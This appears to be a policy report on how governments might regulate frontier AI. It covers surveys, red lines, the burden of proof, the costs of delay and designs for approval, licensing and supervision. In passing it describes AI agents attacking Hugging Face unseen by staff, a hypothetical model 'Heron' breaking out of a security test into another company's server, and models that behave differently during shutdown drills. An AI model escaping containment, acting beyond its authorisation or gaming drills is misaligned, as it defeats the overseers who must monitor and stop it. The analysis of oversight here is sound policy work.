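Before answering, respondents also read a description saying that many researchers expected superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI within perhaps months or weeks. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", so it was not especially one-sided. A bigger problem is that people tended to agree with whatever the survey offered. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software were both among the three most popular approaches, although they are very different in practice. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was the most popular approach.

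Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a later survey of 1,004 likely voters, found that 69% favoured prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, while 9% were opposed. Also, 80% chose a future in which humans stay in charge over one of fast progress and light rules. But the first option also promised protection for children, strong privacy and accountable companies, so it is unsurprising that only 10% rejected it.

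Polls from news organisations suggest that the public wants care more than prohibition. In December 2025, eight in ten voters told Fox News they preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The surveys also show both distrust and hope. In May 2026, 78% of respondents told CBS News/YouGov (2026) that AI companies encourage AI use to gain more power for themselves, and 71% said the companies do so to make scientific and medical advances.

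These results show that developers can't assume the public agrees with their pace. They don't amount to consent or refusal, because answering a question online commits nobody to anything and most respondents have thought about it only briefly. They also don't show clearly who the public thinks should decide instead. Bryson Gillette found that international scientific organisations and national regulators were the most popular choices, with AI companies fourth, but in the AP-NORC survey 39% trusted neither American party to handle AI well.

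### Red lines

If the public did agree to a risk, the objection from consent would disappear. A red line is supposed to hold anyway.

The law already contains a few limits of this kind. Under the UN Convention against Torture, no exceptional circumstances, including war, can justify torture. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects, even to save more lives.

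People defend such limits in two ways. Some believe that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Others think that officials under pressure will weigh the harms badly, so taking the decision away from them in advance is safer. The second defence is easier to accept but makes the limits less firm, since new facts could lead people to reconsider them, as with Koonin's proposed prohibitions. The first has trouble with extreme cases, and Nozick himself left open whether people may violate rights to prevent a moral catastrophe.

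The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* applies the idea of limits that no benefit may override to AI. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which manage the call, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments for an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. So have OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. With less than four weeks left, an agreement on time looks very unlikely. Even if governments signed one, later steps, such as working out how rival countries could check on each other, would be difficult.

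The campaign's organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Their examples of forbidden uses include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and using it for mass surveillance. Their examples of forbidden behaviours include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and a system copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation. The campaign does not endorse any particular line. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it also postponed the hardest disagreements.

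Several of the examples are less absolute than the definition. A ban on unauthorised self-improvement still permits self-improvement that someone has authorised. The organisers also cite OpenAI's promise to halt development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can meet that condition, so the promise is closer to an approval rule than to an absolute limit.

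A company can hold a red line even when doing so harms its own interests. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to uphold the same limits. Tegmark concluded that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

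### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* was published in October 2025, a month after the Global Call. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. It has more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

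The prohibition is not a red line in the strict sense, because it could be lifted if its conditions were met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement calling for it, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The second condition rests on the consent argument, since the public would still have to approve a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe.

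Both conditions need much clearer definitions before a government could apply them. Scientists rarely agree unanimously, so somebody would have to decide how many dissenters a broad consensus can include and whether a developer's own researchers count. Public buy-in could mean a majority in American polls, an act of Congress, or approval in most of the world's countries. A critic could reasonably suspect that the conditions will never be met, and a supporter could worry that a clever advertising campaign would be enough to secure public buy-in.

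The scope of the prohibition is also unclear. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, describes it as outperforming all humans at "most" of them. A system that beat everyone at science and programming but was poor at managing people might meet only the second description. Developers also can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it, so a workable ban would have to stop them some way short of superintelligence.

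### Human dignity and papal teaching

Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the pope on AI, was among the first signatories. Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026). An encyclical is a letter of papal teaching. It may influence what Catholics, about a sixth of the world's population, ask of their governments, but it creates no legal duty for a developer.

Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. His predecessor, Francis, had called for a binding international treaty on AI in December 2023 and told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

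Francis's limit on weapons applies even to an autonomous weapon that kills fewer civilians than human soldiers do, because he holds that only a person can take moral responsibility for killing. Someone who cares mainly about the number of victims will find this hard to accept. But the reasoning does not require religious belief, and the German court's judgment on hijacked aircraft also rested on human dignity.

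### From a principle to a rule

By 2019 companies, governments and other groups had published more than 80 ethical codes for AI, and most such codes include dignity, fairness and human control. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that these codes would achieve little by themselves. Many were modelled on medical ethics, where a short list of principles works tolerably well, but Mittelstadt thought AI development lacked four things that make the principles work in medicine. Doctors and patients share a goal, the patient's health, while a developer's duties to its shareholders can conflict with the interests of users. Medicine also has a long professional history that gives its principles a settled meaning. It has tested methods for putting them into practice, and doctors who ignore them can lose their licence.

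The comparison makes medicine look somewhat better than its record, since doctors broke their own principles for a long time before anyone held them to account. Mittelstadt also did not conclude that principles were useless. One of his proposals was to license developers of high-risk AI, much as states license doctors.

The principle that humans must be able to stop an AI system shows how much is left to decide. It has overwhelming support: 83% of the likely voters in the Future of Life Institute survey agreed that people must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists a similar "termination principle", which would prohibit developing systems that people can't immediately terminate after losing control of them. A legislature might turn it into this rule:

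1. The rule binds any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI.
2. The company must be able to halt every running copy of its models within one minute.
3. A government inspector tests this twice a year without warning.
4. If a model fails, it stays switched off until it passes.

The spending limit, which follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggestion, leaves out smaller developers whose systems might be just as hard to stop. Even a large company can't halt copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. The legislature could make the company responsible for those copies, which would in effect ban it from publishing its models' weights, or it could exempt them. California's SB 1047 exempted them by requiring a shutdown capability only for models under the developer's control. With both the spending limit and this exemption, a rule that humans must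 be able to stop the system would require only that large companies be able to stop their own copies.

The one-minute test is probably feasible, since OpenAI's central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. But the test measures only whether staff can stop a model, not whether they will know when to do so. None of the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack suggests that OpenAI's agents resisted being turned off. Staff did not turn them off in time because they did not know what the agents were doing, so OpenAI might have passed this test the week of the attack. A second rule would have to require monitoring. Halting a model also does not remove programs it has already left on other people's servers, and a model that recognised a drill might behave differently in a real emergency.

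Having an inspector judge the result of a drill prevents the company from assessing itself, but the inspector needs to know how many copies exist and where, which only the company can readily say. People also disagree about who should be allowed to order a shutdown outside a drill. If only the company can, the public depends on its willingness to switch off a profitable product. Giving a minister the same power would let the government shut down a service that millions of people use, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety.

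Whether the rule remains a limit depends on the penalty for breaking it. A fine would let a rich company treat a breach as an expense. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) found something similar when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they were paying for the extra time. Keeping the model switched off avoids this problem, but it harms everyone who relies on the model, including hospitals and banks. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider how a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A legislature would probably want a similar exception, and the more important a model became, the more often its developer could use that exception.

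## Acting before the evidence is complete, and the cost of delay

A legislature that passed a shutdown rule now would not know how likely anyone is to need it. Lawmakers will probably have to decide before the disagreement over the size of the risk is settled. Until it is settled, either developers must show that a model is safe enough to release, or officials must show that it is too dangerous.

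### The burden of proof

The law already uses both approaches. An American drug company must show regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so a drug with thin evidence stays off the market. A software company can sell most products until somebody shows that they cause harm.

People who want AI regulated more like drugs often appeal to the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not put off cost-effective measures because the science is incomplete. The strong form shifts the burden of proof. In the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists placed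 it on "the proponent of the activity". Sunstein takes the strong form to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

The policy writer Adam Thierer defends the opposite default, "permissionless innovation", under which people may build and release new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), applying this default to AI would limit government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through voluntary standards.

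Neither burden is workable if taken literally. Requiring developers to prove safety would amount to a ban, because they can't prove that a general-purpose model will never help anyone do something terrible. If officials had to prove harm instead, most regulation would be ruled out, since an official who has never had access to a model can't prove that it is dangerous. Courts distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, a distinction that is useful here. The developer has the model, the test results and the engineers, so it makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence, even if officials must then persuade a court that the model is too dangerous.

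### Precaution against precaution

Sunstein considers the weak form a truism, useful mainly against companies that demand certainty before accepting any rule. He rejects the strong form because it forbids inaction as well as action. For example, a regulator who applied strong precaution to nuclear reactors would ban them because of possible accidents. But Winter and Bullock think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power would have prevented, so strong precaution would also forbid the ban. Similarly, withholding an AI model that could help attackers break into software also withholds it from the people trying to repair that software.

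Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because they dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain, and partly because they concentrate on dangers that come easily to mind. The Hugging Face attack is easier to picture, because it has a known date and victim, than the death of some unidentified patient because AI research produced a drug two years late. Concentrating on easily pictured dangers can also favour developers, since a catastrophe that has never happened is hard to picture.

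The objection works against a precautionary principle that covers every risk, but a narrower one may survive it. Sunstein himself defended special precautions against irreversible, catastrophic harms in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). This approach would put preventing extinction ahead of avoiding delays to a new medicine, but it wouldn't settle what to do if advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic.

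For the weak form, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This approach avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but it works only if the evidence arrives early enough for the controls to make a difference.

### Collingridge's dilemma

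In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses often depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

Winter and Bullock give examples of legislation that came too early. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. They also cite SB 1047, which set a minimum training cost of $100 million for the models it covered. Months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a regulator relying on the $100 million threshold would still have missed the model.

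Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, warned in *What Should Be Done* about the cost of holding back new models. Developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before rivals catch up, and investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell to the whole world. If the government blocked those sales, Ball thought, a market panic could spread to companies that make batteries or generate power. This is a reason not to restrict models abruptly, but it also suggests that restricting them has already become expensive, as the other half of Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

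Winter and Bullock point out that regulatory systems are also hard to change once they exist, so a government that acts early on bad information may be stuck with the result. They would let an agency define which models count as "frontier" and update the definition. They also favour rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority can collect all the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. Amodei accepts in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators therefore often misjudge complicated economic trade-offs and write rules that are burdensome and ineffective.

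Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge is a good reason not to let officials decide which uses of AI are worthwhile, since hospitals and small businesses will discover uses that no official would think of. It is a weaker argument against testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Customers don't have that knowledge and prices don't convey it, but a few developers have most of it, and an inspector can visit them.

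### The price of a three-month delay

If a new generation of AI would yield $1 trillion of benefit a year, delaying it by three months would cost $250 billion. If the AI might also cause a $50 trillion loss, the delay would have to cut the chance of that loss by at least 0.5 percentage points to be worth its cost, because 0.5% of $50 trillion is $250 billion. In general, the required cut in probability is the yearly benefit times the length of the delay in years, divided by the possible loss.

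| Yearly benefit | Delay | Possible loss | Necessary cut in the chance of loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | 3 months | $50 trillion | 0.5 points |
| $200 billion | 3 months | $50 trillion | 0.1 points |
| $5 trillion | 3 months | $50 trillion | 2.5 points |
| $1 trillion | 2 years | $50 trillion | 4 points |
| $1 trillion | 3 months | $1 trillion | 25 points |

The lower the initial risk, the larger the share of it a delay must remove to cut it by half a percentage point. If the chance of the loss is 10%, the delay has to remove a twentieth of it. If the chance is 1%, the delay has to remove half. If it is 0.4%, even a three-month delay that removed the risk completely would not be worth $250 billion. People who put the risk at 5% and at 50% could therefore agree on the same short delay, while someone who puts it far below 1% could reasonably oppose it.

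The benefit figure is easy to exaggerate. Customers can keep using the old model while they wait for the new one, so a delay postpones only the improvement. If the new model is worth $200 billion a year more than the old one, the necessary cut is 0.1 points.

The estimate can also be too low. If the benefit grows by 3% a year and the delay pushes back all of that growth, the benefit is smaller in later years too. At a 5% annual discount rate, the three-month delay then costs a little over $600 billion, and the necessary cut rises to about 1.2 points.

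The delay must also reduce the danger, not just postpone it. A developer that waits three months and then releases the same model with the same safeguards has spent the $250 billion for almost no reduction in danger.

### Extinction as an infinite loss

Fifty trillion dollars is less than half of the world's annual output, so it is far too low an estimate of the loss from human extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A three-month delay would then be worth its cost if it cut the chance of extinction by about three in a million.

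Some scholars treat extinction as an infinite loss. Any reduction in its probability would then justify any finite sacrifice, so a one-in-a-trillion reduction would justify a delay of a thousand years. The same reasoning would rule out almost any new technology if someone could describe a conceivable way for it to cause extinction.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss also makes a large risk of it equivalent to a small one. Ten per cent of an infinite loss is infinite, and so is 1%, so a delay that reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% would show no gain.

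Winter and Bullock call the argument theoretically sound but doubt that it means governments should restrict AI, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both acting and waiting carry some chance of extinction, a government can still choose whichever makes extinction less likely. That rule is reasonable, but to apply it the government has to estimate whether a delay would lower the total risk, and the infinite value was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

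### Counting lives instead of dollars

Another approach counts lives instead of putting a price on them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 15.5 million in three months. If we assume, very generously, that the delayed AI would have saved all of them, a three-month delay still saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it cuts the chance of eight billion deaths by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

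In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also worked on *Racing to the Precipice*, counts years of life instead, and his results favour moving much faster. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives people more expected years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to one in three.

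Bostrom then lets the danger fall by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. His formula gives these best waiting times:

| Initial chance of extinction | Danger falls 1% a year | Danger falls 10% a year | Danger falls 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the initial danger is high and research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, people die while waiting for little improvement, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

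The model overstates the harm of a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people (one in 40) die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people who can expect to live another 40 years are unlikely to die in the next two.

The simple version also counts only the total number of years lived. Bostrom notes that the chance of extinction can represent the expected share of people killed. Under the simple version, it would therefore be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

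In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, most of what living people actually want, and their consent. The first omission matters most to the calculation, because future people would lose far more from human extinction than from superintelligence arriving ten years late. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from their point of view, even very long delays could be worthwhile. In the new paper, he acknowledges that he considers only existing people and says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

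### What to do with the time

Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful once the dangerous system exists but before its developer deploys it widely. Researchers can then test the system itself, instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with safety work. In his models, the best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years.

A pause that comes too early may achieve little and leave people less willing to pause again. Computer chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more suddenly when training resumes. These risks are hypothetical, and some are easier to avoid than others. For instance, a pause with a fixed list of tasks is less likely to look pointless afterwards.

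OpenAI's eleven-day stop in September 2026 had a specific task, which was to secure the company's training systems. Proposals for longer slowdowns are usually vaguer. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". That gives the slowdowns an end point, but somebody still has to write the standards.

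Ball doubts that anyone can write good standards without releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable with very tight safeguards, and Ball thinks that watching large numbers of people use it would have helped the company loosen them safely. That learning stopped when the government cut off access. This is a good argument against long delays to public release, at least for dangers that show up as many small failures. But public release is a poor way to learn about a danger whose first clear example might be a catastrophe. The argument also does not apply to training before release, when there are no public users to learn from, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

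### Anthropic's move from disclosure to binding rules

Amodei's explanation of Anthropic's position follows Collingridge's dilemma closely. He wrote in June 2026 that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape human control, but could not tell what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law, he argued, would probably have required a lot of useless work and missed the most important risks.

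He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety framework. Requirements that turned out to matter little could take up most of the company's compliance effort, while the framework left out serious risks. Anthropic could rewrite its framework much more easily than a legislature could rewrite a law. He says these concerns gave him mixed feelings about SB 1047.

Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws first, in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that published tests and incident reports would later help lawmakers write narrower rules. Amodei changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. In June he called for compulsory outside testing and for a government power to block dangerous models, modeled on aircraft regulation. Anthropic's companion statement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that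 transparency alone was "no longer sufficient", though it accepted that governments could begin with a lighter approach and tighten it later.

This sequence is reasonable and close to the one Sunstein recommended. But the decisive evidence came from Anthropic's own model, so the company would have had it without a disclosure law. The sequence also leaves little time for the last step. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and he thought governments were already at least a year behind. If evidence that appeared in spring 2026 leads to a law two years later, the law will govern models far more capable than the one that prompted it.

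He changed his own position faster than that. In June he warned against adopting stricter measures before the evidence supported them, although he thought they might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon". In September, after the Hugging Face attack, he called for limits on the pace of development.

### Building the capacity before using it

To address the timing problem, Winter and Bullock proposed in April 2026 that the government prepare to regulate before deciding whether it should. It would hire technical experts, fund public testing of models, require developers to report to it, protect whistleblowers and help companies guard their models from theft. Winter and Bullock believe these steps would hardly slow innovation, so the main cost would fall on taxpayers. They want governments to spend almost without limit on them, because expertise and secure ways of sharing information take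 years to build.

The events of June support their worry about unprepared governments. According to Ball, even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to get a new model approved. Officials had dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, within days of hiring him, and its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. An agency with working tests might have cleared the models sooner, or given a better reason for holding them back.

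The case for almost unlimited spending is weaker. Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes are so high that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money many times over. That is uncomfortably close to the infinite-loss argument, and it would support nearly any project related to AI. The spending would still have to be compared with other uses of the same experts and money.

They also face the objection that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that collecting information or hiring experts is hard to abuse. But they concede that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. A prepared government can still act too late if nobody has agreed beforehand on what should trigger action.

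### Those who would still wait

In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. After the November elections, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a presidential veto gave the new Congress a chance to pass light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

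Many people who resist strict rules now accept some binding ones. Ball opposes licensing individual models but would turn state disclosure laws into federal law and have government-approved private auditors inspect the largest developers. Certification might be compulsory, or developers might seek it to win government contracts or protection from lawsuits. The auditors would begin by checking whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, because Ball thinks nobody yet knows how to write a better standard. On this view, outside inspection can start before anyone knows enough to write detailed safety rules.

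Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, thinks the warnings from AI companies should have ended the debate over whether government needs to act. To work out how it should act, she proposes a bipartisan commission like those that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 commission took about 20 months to report. At the same pace, a commission that started in January 2027 would finish in September 2028, so Baird wants some steps taken right away, including a requirement for embedded independent reviewers.

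## How the proposed regimes would work

A commission like the one Baird wants could choose from many designs, most of which borrow from an industry that governments already regulate. They differ in which developers they cover, what a developer has to show, who judges it, and what happens if the developer fails.

An invented case makes the differences easier to follow. A developer called Larch has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. It uses 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model called Heron. Near the end of training, Heron breaks out of a security test and enters another company's server. Larch fixes the test, finishes the training and has Heron spend two months writing code for its successor. Larch then releases Heron to the public, although some staff think the model is too good at hacking.

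### Approval before release, as for aircraft and drugs

Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines when he argued for stricter oversight in June 2026. American regulators approve aircraft and medicines differently. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new aircraft design once the manufacturer has shown, through calculations, ground tests and flights, that it meets published standards. The agency can later ground every aircraft of that type.

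Before a drug company first tests a drug in people, it must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, which has 30 days to stop the trial. After further trials on larger groups of patients, the company must apply to the agency to sell the drug, and a standard review takes about ten months.

An agency modeled on aviation regulation would not review Heron until Larch applied to release it, after the break-out. One modeled on drug regulation could also require permission for risky experiments, such as a hacking test on an unfinished model.

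Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in autumn 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a set compute threshold would have to submit their models to a new programme in the Department of Energy before putting them on the market.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, a bill from July 2026, focuses on access. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Larch earns about $5.5 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 2% of its revenue. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model without a compute threshold,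 as any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition would include a small but dangerous model, though a developer could not be sure whether the law applied until it had tested the model for those abilities.

Koonin argues against release tests on the grounds that no fixed test could keep up with products this flexible. An aircraft is built for one purpose, while people will use Heron for things that neither Larch nor the agency has thought of, and Larch may update it every few weeks. A ten-month review would also take longer than the few months in which, according to Ball, a developer earns back much of a model's cost.

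An approval rule could meet part of this objection by covering only a few severe dangers and exempting minor updates, much as aviation regulators handle small changes to a certified design. The rule would still need a pass mark. Aviation regulators could use evidence from decades of crashes to set theirs, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model might escape control.

### OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework

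In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law. Both want outside evaluation of the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen after an evaluator gives an unfavorable report.

OpenAI's blueprint would make developers submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release, once the center had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings with its response and remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

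In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) annotated the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology. She objects most to the deadline, which would restrain developers least when the government was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Publishing a warning or suing afterwards would not undo a catastrophe either.

Without a veto, no single official could decide what the public may use. This is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's decision to withhold it, and Khan also recognises it. The worry is more than theoretical, because that same month the government cut off access to two Anthropic models by secret letter. But a veto with published criteria and a right of appeal would also guard against that kind of abuse, and someone could still stop Heron.

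Anthropic (2026) set out its plan eight days after OpenAI, in a document called the Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control
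- automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three

Each developer would publish a safety framework, a report on each significant new model and, every six months, a wider risk report. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential but could otherwise publish its concerns, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

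Anthropic's summary says government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous models. The framework itself lists that power only under "possible approaches". An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

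The framework does not require a developer to get clearance before releasing a model. Larch would publish its report on Heron when it released the model, and the agency would look for violations afterward. Amodei compared this plan to aircraft regulation, but an airline cannot fly passengers in a new design until the regulator has approved it.

Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency's power, which lawmakers could combine. One would require the agency to go to court for each penalty. Another would stop it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If Larch and its evaluator both considered Heron safe, government scientists who disagreed could do nothing unless they found fault with the evaluation. That would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but it would also leave the final judgment on safety to a private evaluator.

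### Licences

A licence applies to the developer, so the authority can act long before there is a finished model to test. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, has to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about its security, staff and emergency plans, and the commission can suspend its licence later. Under such a system, Larch would have to show before training Heron that it could contain its models, and it could lose the right to continue because of the break-out.

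The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would create a register of large developers. A large developer could not develop, release or operate a frontier model without filing a current statement and paying a fee. The statement covers only the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the bill gives officials no power to reject a developer as unsafe. The penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day.

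A true licence gives officials power over the whole company. A president who wanted a favour from Larch could delay its renewal. Written criteria, fixed deadlines and quick appeals to a court would help, and other industries have operated under such terms for decades. Officials may also never dare to withdraw a licence from a company whose models hospitals and banks depend on. A licensing law would therefore need smaller penalties as well, such as suspending one kind of training.

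### Supervision and embedded evaluators

Koonin prefers the approach bank examiners use. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work at the largest American banks year-round. They read internal records, question staff, give the bank a confidential rating and tell managers what to fix and by when. If the managers don't comply, the agency can issue a public order, fine the bank, restrict its business or remove people from their jobs.

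In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examines how this mix of inside information and official discretion could work for AI. Discretion suits an industry whose dangers keep changing, because officials can't write good detailed rules for it. Even without a rule about hacking tests, a supervisor at Larch could tell the company to switch on its monitoring.

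But a supervisor can see a problem and still fail to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had not forced the bank to fix the problems in time. A law could set automatic consequences for overdue findings, such as a stop on new training runs, but each would reduce the discretion that makes supervision attractive.

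Embedded evaluators have much of a bank examiner's access but not the legal powers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators by November.

An evaluator who works at a developer's offices every day can learn things the developer would leave out of a report. An embedded evaluator at Larch could have read the engineers' messages on the day Heron escaped and heard from the staff who opposed its release. OpenAI executives reportedly brushed aside security warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and an embedded evaluator there could have disclosed this.

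If confidentiality rules barred Larch's evaluator from telling outsiders, the company could ignore the warning. The SAFE AI Act would solve this by making the evaluators government employees and letting the Commerce Secretary block a release. A milder solution would legally require evaluators to warn an agency and protect those who do. Neither solution would stop a developer from holding its important conversations elsewhere.

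### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Governments may struggle to hire enough experts to supervise developers. To address this, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments set the results they want and license private companies to regulate developers. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

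The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would put a version of this into law. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
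| Large | More than $50 million earned and at least $1 billion spent | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | More than $5 billion earned and at least $10 billion spent | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

Larch is in the top group. Its auditor would check whether it had followed its own framework, while its verifier would have to decide whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff. It would cover internal use as well as public release, and would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

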